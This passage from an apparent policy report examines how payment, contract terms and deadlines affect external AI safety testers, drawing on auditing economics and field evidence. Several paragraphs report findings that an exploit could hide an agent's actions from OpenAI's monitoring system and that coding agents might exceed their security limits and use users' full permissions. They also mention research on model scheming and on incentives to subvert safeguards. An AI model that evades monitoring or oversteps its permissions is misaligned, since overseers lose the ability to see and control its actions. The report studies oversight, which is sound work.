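| Goodfire at OpenAI (November 2026) | Unknown | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Accenture at Anthropic (September 2026) | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
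| METR at Anthropic (autumn 2026) | METR | "Employee-like", with exceptions | Eight weeks at first, for the incident inquiry | Unknown | Some categories of information, including model architectures |

The right to approve a whole report is much stronger than the right to redact it, because a developer with approval rights can in principle block a report whose conclusion it dislikes. A right to redact lets the developer remove only the kinds of information that the contract covers. OpenAI had the right of approval over METR's evaluation reports, but its November agreements with Apollo and Transluce improve on this by leaving editorial control with the testers.

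It also matters whether a tester can reveal that material was redacted. METR and Redwood could not do so after their monitoring pilot, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, so readers cannot know how much they are missing or whether it would change their view. Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce can say publicly if redactions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the agreement.

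Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about what it learns in conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it confirms the fact independently, for example from logs, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also keep a true statement out of the report when no log supports it.

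OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may interview. Apollo can suggest others, but if an employee not on the approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After October's dismissals, few employees are likely to approach Apollo with embarrassing information if OpenAI must be told first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

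According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo can't easily enforce it. OpenAI may refuse a request for security or intellectual property reasons, and a tester who hasn't seen the material can't tell whether the stated reason is the real one. Transluce can take access disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee is more independent than the staff under assessment, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

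Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could keep some of the most important findings from the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A public report limited to released models may therefore leave out the stage where the summer's worst known failure began.

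METR's new assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

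Two of the four testers may judge work they contributed to. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and it will now assess whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their safeguards. That experience is an advantage, but it would be awkward for both organisations if Apollo found that a method it had helped to refine contributed to such an incentive.

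The difficulty is greater for Goodfire, whose researchers will monitor training runs, debug them and help improve alignment. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This resembles a specialist contractor's work and could well make the models safer, but it is weak evidence of outside scrutiny because a firm that has helped to fix a model is badly placed to certify that the fix worked.

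Anthropic has promised its testers more access than OpenAI has, but it has published fewer of the terms. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators will watch models in training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It also says that many details are still being worked out and that no standards exist for how such evaluators should report their findings. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's share will go to Accenture as fees, or whether Accenture can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes. If Accenture's evaluators have an employee's access but no right to publish, their work would mostly be useful to Anthropic.

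### What testers say about deadlines and pressure

The firmest evidence about deadlines is a disclosure by SecureBio. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of independent evaluations, says that these often need at least 20.

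Dave Kasten, head of policy at the testing group Palisade Research, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. This is one informed person's estimate, but SecureBio's experience and the short tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 are consistent with it. A short deadline can help a developer even when the tester is honest. In four days, a tester may find an obvious danger but miss a subtle one, so the report on a hurried test tends to list fewer problems.

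There is less evidence that developers directly pressure testers over their findings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" and that evaluators must decide which terms they can accept with dignity. Lawrence Chan's remark about staying on developers' good side describes a similar worry from inside a testing organisation. Both men describe developers' bargaining power, but neither they nor anyone else interviewed in these reports describes a developer asking for a different result. A non-disclosure agreement could easily hide such a request, and a tester who had already softened a draft might never be asked.

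In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed its outside testers as the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). It said it reported their findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what to include. The answer identifies who had early access to the o3 model, but it is OpenAI's own account and doesn't mention disagreements.

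The evidence on social closeness is also qualitative. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues give no sample size, so it is unclear how common the entanglement is.

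Closeness between testers and developers could distort a test even under better contracts. If both worry mainly about models escaping human control, both may overlook a more ordinary harm, and the tester will sincerely report that it found nothing. The remedy would be to bring in testers with other backgrounds, not to change who pays METR or Apollo.

### The developers' case and the critics' case

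Developers argue that they need to choose and pay testers because nobody else can currently arrange the work fast enough. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite. No existing public fund could hire and assign a tester in that time, and Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Waiting for one would mean several generations of models with less outside testing. But developers control their own release dates, so their argument would be more convincing if they gave testers longer than the four days SecureBio had.

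Expertise is also scarce. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and few other organisations can examine a training run. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. A developer presumably knows which specialists its model needs, but it also has a stake in what they find. A company that wanted a reassuring report could choose an honest tester whose methods were unlikely to find the problem, without corrupting anyone.

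Security is the developers' strongest argument for choosing their own testers. AI companies worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, and there is a security case for having testers work on the developer's premises. OpenAI reviews Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before they start. Some screening of this kind is hard to object to, but it doesn't require giving developers a free choice of tester. A developer could have the right to reject a particular person for a stated reason, and someone else could judge whether the reason was good.

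In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors under controlled terms. They want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

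Critics think a developer's control over its tester defeats the purpose of independent testing. Kalkar and colleagues argue that when companies can shop around for testers, testers have an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, testers could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what its four assessors can investigate and has given each different terms.

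Some of the critics have interests of their own. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Fathom designed the licensing scheme that Freedman recommends and helped draft a federal bill containing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals. The critics' arguments deserve to be judged on their merits, as do those of testers with disclosed ties.

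OpenAI responded to criticism of its November agreements by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic says the partnership is non-exclusive and that it will work with several evaluators. Having more testers would help if they could compare results, because a company would find it harder to find several lenient testers than one. It would help much less if each tester saw a different part of the company, as OpenAI's four testers will.

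On balance, developers have a good case for vetting the people who enter their buildings and a reasonable one for paying for the testing until someone else does. Neither requires them to control which tester is chosen, which staff it can interview or what its report says. Refusing all payment is not a full solution. METR avoids company money but still depends on developers for access, and philanthropists would struggle to match the sums that Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend.

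### What the documents leave open

A contract can show that a tester had a reason to please a developer and that the developer had a chance to shape the report, but not that anyone changed a finding. Epoch had a reason to please its funder, and OpenAI had access to the test problems, but the public record contains no altered score. Accenture has a product to sell but has barely begun its evaluations.

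Testers sometimes publish unfavourable findings about a company they depend on, against their own apparent interests. METR and Redwood both still depended on OpenAI for future access when they reported that an exploit in its monitoring system could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, and that its coding agents might have been able to get around security limits and use their users' full permissions. They added that they had not verified OpenAI's claim to have patched its production safeguards. But published findings do not show how many unfavourable ones testers left out, and in this case the testers could not disclose what, if anything, OpenAI had redacted.

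No study appears to have measured whether payment or dependence biases AI testers' findings. Kalkar and colleagues say more research is needed on how conflicts of interest affect evaluators' judgements. Simply comparing paid and unpaid testers would not settle the question, because their engagements also differ in access, time and subject. Accenture might find more problems than METR only because it had more access, or fewer because Anthropic had asked it to examine a safer model. A fair test would give both kinds of tester the same model, access and deadline, preferably with known flaws planted in advance.

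Redactions would be easier to study because OpenAI has both METR and Redwood's full report and the public summary, and its Safety and Security Committee will hold both versions of Transluce's report. Anyone allowed to compare the versions could count the favourable and unfavourable findings OpenAI removed and check whether each removal protected a real secret.

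## What incentive models predict about testers

Economists have long studied how dependence on a client would affect a self-interested accountant or credit-rating agency. They model what each party would do, given what it wants and knows, and these models can show which contract terms create a temptation and what would remove it.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the joint probability that auditors "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach", as Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng quote it in *Measuring audit quality*. In symbols:

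quality = P(fault found) × P(fault reported, once found)

Skill, time and access make a tester more likely to find a serious fault, and independence makes it more likely to report what it finds. A tester that finds 90% of serious faults but reports only half of those has a quality of 45%, the share of all serious faults that it reports. A less skilled tester that finds 60% and reports 90% of those has a quality of 54%. Training the first tester to find every fault would raise its quality by only 5 percentage points, while getting it to report everything it found would raise it by 45.

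The definition also distinguishes two ways a developer can hinder an honest tester. Giving SecureBio four days instead of five lowered the chance of finding a fault, and redacting a report can lower the chance that the public hears of one. The definition fits AI less well where experts disagree about what counts as a fault, because a tester who describes a dangerous capability as "moderate" hasn't missed it or exactly withheld it.

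### A simple reporting decision

Suppose a tester has found a serious problem and cares only about money. It reports the problem if

qV < dL

where V is the future profit it expects from the client, q is the added chance of losing the client by reporting, d is the chance that somebody exposes its silence, and L is what it loses if they do.

In an invented example, V is $5 million, q is 0.4, L is $20 million and d is 0.05. Reporting then costs the tester an expected $2 million (qV) and silence an expected $1 million (dL), so the tester does better by staying silent. If d rises to 0.15, the expected cost of silence rises to $3 million and the tester does better by reporting. The two costs are equal when d is 0.10. With the other values as first given, raising L above $40 million or cutting q below 0.2 would also make reporting the better choice.

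Larger penalties would help only up to a point, because a small firm can't lose more than it has. If this firm were worth $10 million, d would have to exceed 0.2 however large the penalty in the contract. Repeating some of the tests would raise d, and having someone other than the developer choose the tester would lower q. For METR, which takes no fees, V would be the value of continued access.

Accounting cases give a rough idea of how large d might be. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor who had signed the accounts in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresentation, or 17%. That is above the 10% in the example, but it covers only misrepresentation that came to light. If an equal number of cases stayed hidden, the rate would be about 9%, and a tester would again gain by staying silent. But some of the auditors who were not charged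 had probably been deceived themselves, so a complicit auditor may face a higher risk.

DeAngelo thought large auditors had more reason to be honest. According to SciSpace's summary of her argument, an auditor with more clients has more to lose by failing to report a breach it has discovered. In the example, L = $20 million could represent the loss of four other clients worth $5 million each. With d at 0.05, the tester would need more than eight such clients for honesty to be more profitable. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a specialist tester may never have that many.

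The argument also depends on the other clients wanting to leave. A company has good reason to drop a discredited accountant, because investors may stop trusting its accounts. An AI developer has a similar reason only if governments or customers distrust reports from a discredited tester. If they don't, a reputation for leniency could even bring the tester work.

### Collusion

In this simple decision, the developer only keeps or drops the tester. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models a secret side deal between a supervisor, like the tester, and an agent, like the developer. A principal hires the supervisor to watch the agent, who knows something the principal doesn't, such as how productive the agent could be. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of this, and can hide the proof but not forge it. The supervisor and agent will both honour any deal they make.

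Tirole's main result is that the principal loses nothing by offering only contracts that leave the supervisor and agent nothing to gain from a side deal. Such contracts are expensive because the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for handing over proof as the agent would pay to suppress it. To keep that payment down, the principal also reduces what the agent could gain from suppression, even if this weakens the agent's incentive to work hard.

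For AI testing, the principal could be a government, the supervisor a tester and the agent a developer. If proof of a dangerous capability would cost the developer $10 million in delays, the developer would pay up to $10 million to suppress it, and the government would have to offer the tester about as much to report it. If the delay would cost only $1 million, a reward of about $1 million would be enough. Stricter consequences for developers therefore give them more reason to corrupt testers. This is a poor reason to allow the release of dangerous models, but testers need more protection when a release depends on their findings. The side payment could also take the form of a consulting contract or a job offer instead of a bribe.

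*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal made before the inspection, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. In an AI test, the tester could agree to ask only a narrow set of questions. This would be harder to uncover, because the transcripts would contain nothing to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of deal if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply, but testing an advanced model thoroughly is expensive.

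Tirole's assumption that evidence can be verified fits some AI findings better than others. A transcript of a model breaking into a server is hard to dispute, whereas "we found no dangerous capability" is a judgement. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort study a supervisor whose information nobody can verify. The best contract matches the one from a simple model with verifiable evidence and some friction in making side deals. Tirole's approach can therefore still be used when evidence can't be verified, though the friction then depends on what is at stake and how accurate the supervision is.

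### Shopping for a favourable result

A client can also get a lenient report without corrupting anyone. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models companies that sell investments and pay agencies to rate them. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency gets an imperfect signal of which. The agency shows the seller its proposed rating, and the seller pays only if it decides to publish the rating. Some investors understand this conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. If a bad investment defaults and investors learn that the agency lied about its signal, they ignore the agency's ratings from then on.

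In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency that gets a bad signal about an investment inflates the rating when its fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. Suppose the agency's signals are right 80% of the time, a bad investment defaults half the time, and $5 million of future profit is at stake. Lying costs it an expected 0.8 × 0.5 × $5 million = $2 million, so the agency lies if its fee is higher than that. They conclude that inflated ratings are more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures are rarer, and for clients who bring a lot of business.

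The result looks worse for AI because a default is usually easy to notice, while a model with an undetected dangerous capability may never cause a visible disaster. If such a model caused one only 1% of the time, the expected cost of lying would fall from $2 million to $40,000.

Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies can do more harm than one, because the seller has two chances to get a good rating by mistake. With signals that are 80% accurate and independent errors, a bad investment gets a good rating from a single agency 20% of the time, but from at least one of two agencies 36% of the time. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, but this comparison matters only if there are few trusting investors, since otherwise the two agencies would inflate as well. In a two-period version of the model, which derives the reputation cost from future profits,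 a single agency always did better than two.

The model implies two main remedies. If the seller pays upfront regardless of the rating, the agency has no reason to inflate it. If every rating must also be published, the seller can't hide the bad ones. In the model, the two rules together produce the best possible outcome. OpenAI's policy of never tying payment to favourable results resembles the first rule. The second would require a developer to disclose every tester it used and what each one found. Even then, a developer could sound testers out informally before hiring them, a loophole that Bolton and colleagues acknowledge for ratings.

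An agency that is paid upfront may do as little as possible if nobody can observe how carefully it works. The authors therefore want someone to oversee its methods too. A guaranteed fee would help an AI tester report honestly but wouldn't give it a reason to look hard for problems.

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations above the average. An honest evaluator could publish that score accurately and still mislead readers who didn't know about the other 26 variants.

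### Precautions under a deadline

By the same reasoning, a tester who cares only about money skips a safety precaution when the time it takes costs more than the expected penalty for skipping it. Irregular's jobs usually last 48 to 72 hours. In a 48-hour job, a six-hour supervised attempt to escape from the sandbox would take up an eighth of the time.

Suppose those six hours cost the tester $30,000. If skipping them led to an incident that was traced back to the tester in 1 job in 1,000, and each such incident cost it $10 million, the expected penalty would be $10,000, so the tester would skip the attempt. Now suppose the client also checks for a record of the attempt in 1 job in 20 and charges the tester $1 million if it is missing. That would add $50,000 to the expected penalty, so the tester would do the work. The fine is a tenth of the cost of an incident, but it deters skipping more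 because the tester is much more likely to be caught without a record than to be blamed for an incident. A longer deadline could also help by making the six hours cheaper.

A basic connection test, by contrast, takes perhaps a minute, which would cost less than $100 at the same rate, so even a selfish firm should run it. The model therefore explains the open network at Irregular poorly, and a misunderstanding or an oversight seems more likely. However, an engineer's incentives may differ from the firm's, because an engineer who misses a deadline hears about it that day, while the firm may not learn of an incident until months later.

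Higher fines may not reduce skipping by testers if the client also minimises its costs. In a standard inspection game, the client inspects just often enough to make skipping unattractive. If the tester gains $30,000 by skipping and the fine is $1 million, the client inspects 3% of jobs (ignoring the risk of an incident). If the fine doubles, the client inspects only 1.5%. The tester skips as often as before, because its skipping rate depends on what inspections cost the client and what the client gains from catching the tester. The client can avoid this by committing to a fixed inspection rate in the contract.

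Real parties may not settle into such an equilibrium. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) trains one AI model to solve tasks and another to audit it. The paper draws on inspection games but evaluates how the trained models behave instead of relying on the formula.

### Models made for AI auditors

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents the formal model closest to AI testing. In the model, a government licenses private regulators, much like independent verification organisations, to check AI companies. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Unsafe companies move faster but risk a disaster.

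Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. Under a "bounty", the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed a violation. In their main example, good methods cost the regulator 1 unit and catch 60% of unsafe companies, while poor methods cost nothing and catch none. The government pays 1.2 units per company.

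| Regulator's choice, when companies are safe only under good oversight | Net pay with a bounty | Net pay with a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in good methods | −1 | 0.2 |
| Don't invest | 0 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies behave safely once a regulator has good methods, which leaves the regulator with nobody to catch and no income to cover its costs. It stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive pays the regulator for deterrence even when there are no unsafe companies to catch. If poor methods catch nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good ones.

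In the paper's simulation of 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy more successful peers, vigilant pay led many regulators to invest, but not all. When companies became safe out of habit, some regulators grew complacent, and unsafe behaviour could return. Raising the payment increased investment but also "overregulation", in which regulators slow down companies even though society would benefit from the risk. A government regulator with the same detection rate deterred unsafe behaviour more completely but overregulated far more.

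In the model, the government always finds the violations a regulator missed. If it found only a fraction m of them, a regulator with poor methods would keep its pay the rest of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 1/m to make investing worthwhile. At m = 0.25, that is 4 units instead of 1. The government would therefore need its own testing skills, as Bova and colleagues accept. They also assume that the government can force companies to use a regulator, and they discuss capture and collusion without modelling them.

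The warning about bounties may also apply to reputation. If testers win work mainly by finding alarming behaviour, they have a reason to exaggerate it, whereas most worries about AI testers are that they will be too lenient. A tester whose presence keeps a developer careful would also get little credit.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a scheme in which auditors vote on whether add-ons for language models are safe. They put up a stake and lose part of it if they vote with the losing side. In a simulation of 600 rounds with 15 honest auditors and 5 malicious ones, a fully honest auditor's stake grew from 100 to about 189 units, and one who was right 80% of the time still reached about 148. The malicious auditors ended up with almost nothing. But the formal proof that honest voting is profitable assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully, so that the majority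 is always right. In a small group of testers who share clients and assumptions, most could make the same mistake, and the scheme would then penalize anyone who correctly disagreed.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether a company has removed people's data from a trained model. The auditor decides how intensively to inspect based on its own payoff, while the company weighs the model's performance against the risk of a fine. Neither sees the other's decision before choosing. The paper assumes that the auditor already knows the relevant characteristics of the model and how much data the company had to remove, for example from official registries or through legal powers. Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill often lack such information.

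Predictions can also depend on how a model represents people. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates what happens when an evaluator's income depends on the companies it ranks. This was expected to shift market share towards companies that invest in safety, but the runs using language models did not show that shift. The simulation also leaves out the usual delay before evaluations take effect, so it is an extreme case.

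### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that testers file bad reports deliberately. They give little weight to honest error, although it fits the known incidents better than deliberate misreporting does. Under a vigilant incentive, a regulator with good methods would still miss 40% of unsafe companies and lose its pay each time. Penalizing bad luck and laziness alike may drive careful testers out of the market or teach them to hide mistakes. Anthropic's blameless reviews avoid this problem.

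The basic models also leave out professional norms. Vafai (2017) adds morals to a model like Tirole's. In the simple reporting decision, a tester that would need more than $1 million to act against its conscience would report the problem even at d = 0.05. Many people probably go into safety testing because they care about the risks, so the assumption of a purely selfish tester is best used to stress-test a contract. Norms are still a weak substitute for checks, because a developer can choose testers whose norms suit it.

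The most serious omission is harm to people outside the contract. In the deadline example, skipping the escape attempt saved the tester $30,000 and exposed it to an expected penalty of $10,000. If the same 1-in-1,000 incident would also do $50 million of damage to strangers, their expected loss is $50,000, and the attempt is worth its $30,000 cost. The tester has no financial reason to count that loss unless the victims can recover it. The developer may not count it either, so a contract that suits both of them can leave out the precaution.

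## Experiments and records from other inspection industries

We need data on real inspectors, not just incentive models, to learn how often they slant their findings and whether better terms would stop them. Researchers have run an experiment on pollution auditors in India and have compared large numbers of bond ratings, car inspections and factory audits carried out under different terms. No one appears to have run a similar experiment on AI testers.

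### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

Gujarat's audit system already had licensing and rotation, and was quite strict on paper. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that audit teams needed technical qualifications and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports.

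Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Given the low prices, some auditors were presumably inventing readings instead of taking samples.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technicians from independent engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.

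In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. This let them measure how honestly auditors reported under those rules.

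| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since far too many dust readings still fell just below the limit.

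In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported compliance less often at the plants under the new rules. Better firms joining the new scheme would therefore not explain the change.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to how the regulator penalized plants. It usually imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, on plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely on plants slightly over it. Honest reports therefore gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to cut pollution. The size of the average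 effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Why the parts of the reform can't be separated

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors who face back-checks still have a reason to be lenient, because a lenient reputation brings in business. An auditor assigned at random still needs a fee that covers the cost of taking samples.

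Two results give some evidence about individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at the plants under these rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just as accuracy pay began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but no randomly chosen group went without it in the second year, so something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks also seemed to matter on their own. Auditors who had recently had an unexpected back-check at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at such plants.

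### What Gujarat can teach AI testing

The experiment is the best evidence available that an inspector's terms of employment affect what it reports, and that certificates and rotation may not be enough. It also improved reporting without replacing the auditors, which is an encouraging sign about the people involved.

The main difference from AI testing is that pollution has a true value. Two technicians who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, and if one of them always gets lower numbers, somebody can ask why. If a tester rates a model's ability to help with a biological weapon as "moderate", no instrument can show that the right answer was "high". A second expert may disagree, but that could be an honest difference of opinion.

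Much of a tester's work can still be repeated. A back-checker could run a sample of the same hacking tasks on the same version of the model, rescore old transcripts without seeing the original scores, or try to reach the internet from the sandbox. A model can behave differently each time, so the back-checker would have to compare success rates over many runs. The developer would also have to keep the tested version available, with the same safeguards switched off.

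Random back-checks are also more likely to miss a tester that has few engagements. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a team with 15 plants would have about a 96% chance of at least one that year. An AI tester with five engagements would have only a 67% chance. To reach 96%, the back-checker would have to repeat part of the work in about half of the engagements. This would make each test more expensive, although the expense might still be small compared with the harm from a missed danger.

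Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could do roughly the same job, whereas METR, SecureBio and Goodfire have different skills. An authority could still stop the developer from picking the friendliest tester by drawing at random from the two or three qualified for a given question. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. That probably applies to embedded testers, who have to learn how a developer's systems fit together.

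The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The risk looks greater in AI, where back-checkers would probably come from the same small professional circle as the testers. The Gujarat back-checkers came from colleges that never audited this class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors for clients. Universities or national laboratories could back-check AI testers if they had the equipment and access.

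Finally, the audits reduced pollution because a regulator was prepared to act on high readings. An honest report about a dangerous model would have less effect if the developer could release the model anyway.

### Bond ratings before and after a change of payer

Companies that issue bonds want high credit ratings because a high rating lowers the interest they pay. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, then switched to charging issuers.

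*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four years when only Moody's charged issuers as a natural experiment. It compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher during those four years. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category. This lowered a bond's yield by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved issuers $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

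Moody's ratings serve as a control for anything that affected all bonds, such as a change in the economy. They can't rule out some other change at S&P in 1974 that favoured the same bonds, although that would be quite a coincidence. A bigger limitation is that higher ratings are not necessarily wrong. S&P could have been too harsh when investors paid, since investors may prefer cautious ratings. Settling this would require data on how often the bonds in each group later defaulted.

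The study supports the worry about AI developers paying testers. It also suggests looking first at large contracts where a release depends on the result, because these give a tester much more reason to be lenient than small, routine evaluations do. The method would be useful too, because a consistent difference between paid and unpaid testers of the same models would be informative even if nobody knew the models' true risk. But Jiang and colleagues could compare many bonds on a common scale, whereas AI testers rarely examine the same model for the same danger and don't share a scale.

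Having someone other than the developer pay the tester may replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Rules make it costly for some investors to hold low-rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yield without that cost. The equivalent in AI would be a tester paid by businesses that already want to use the model and need a favourable report to show their insurers or regulators. A public fund would avoid that conflict, though the government may also be a customer of the developer.

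Who owns a rating agency can matter even if its fees don't change. Two large investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated bonds from important companies in the two investors' portfolios more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. The study is observational, and S&P's ratings may themselves be wrong. The researchers could look up who owned Moody's and what else those investors held, which outsiders often can't do for a private testing firm or a non-profit.

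### Car inspections and competition

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. Garages can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less, because the state fixes the price of the test. They hope to earn far more from these customers' future repairs than from the test.

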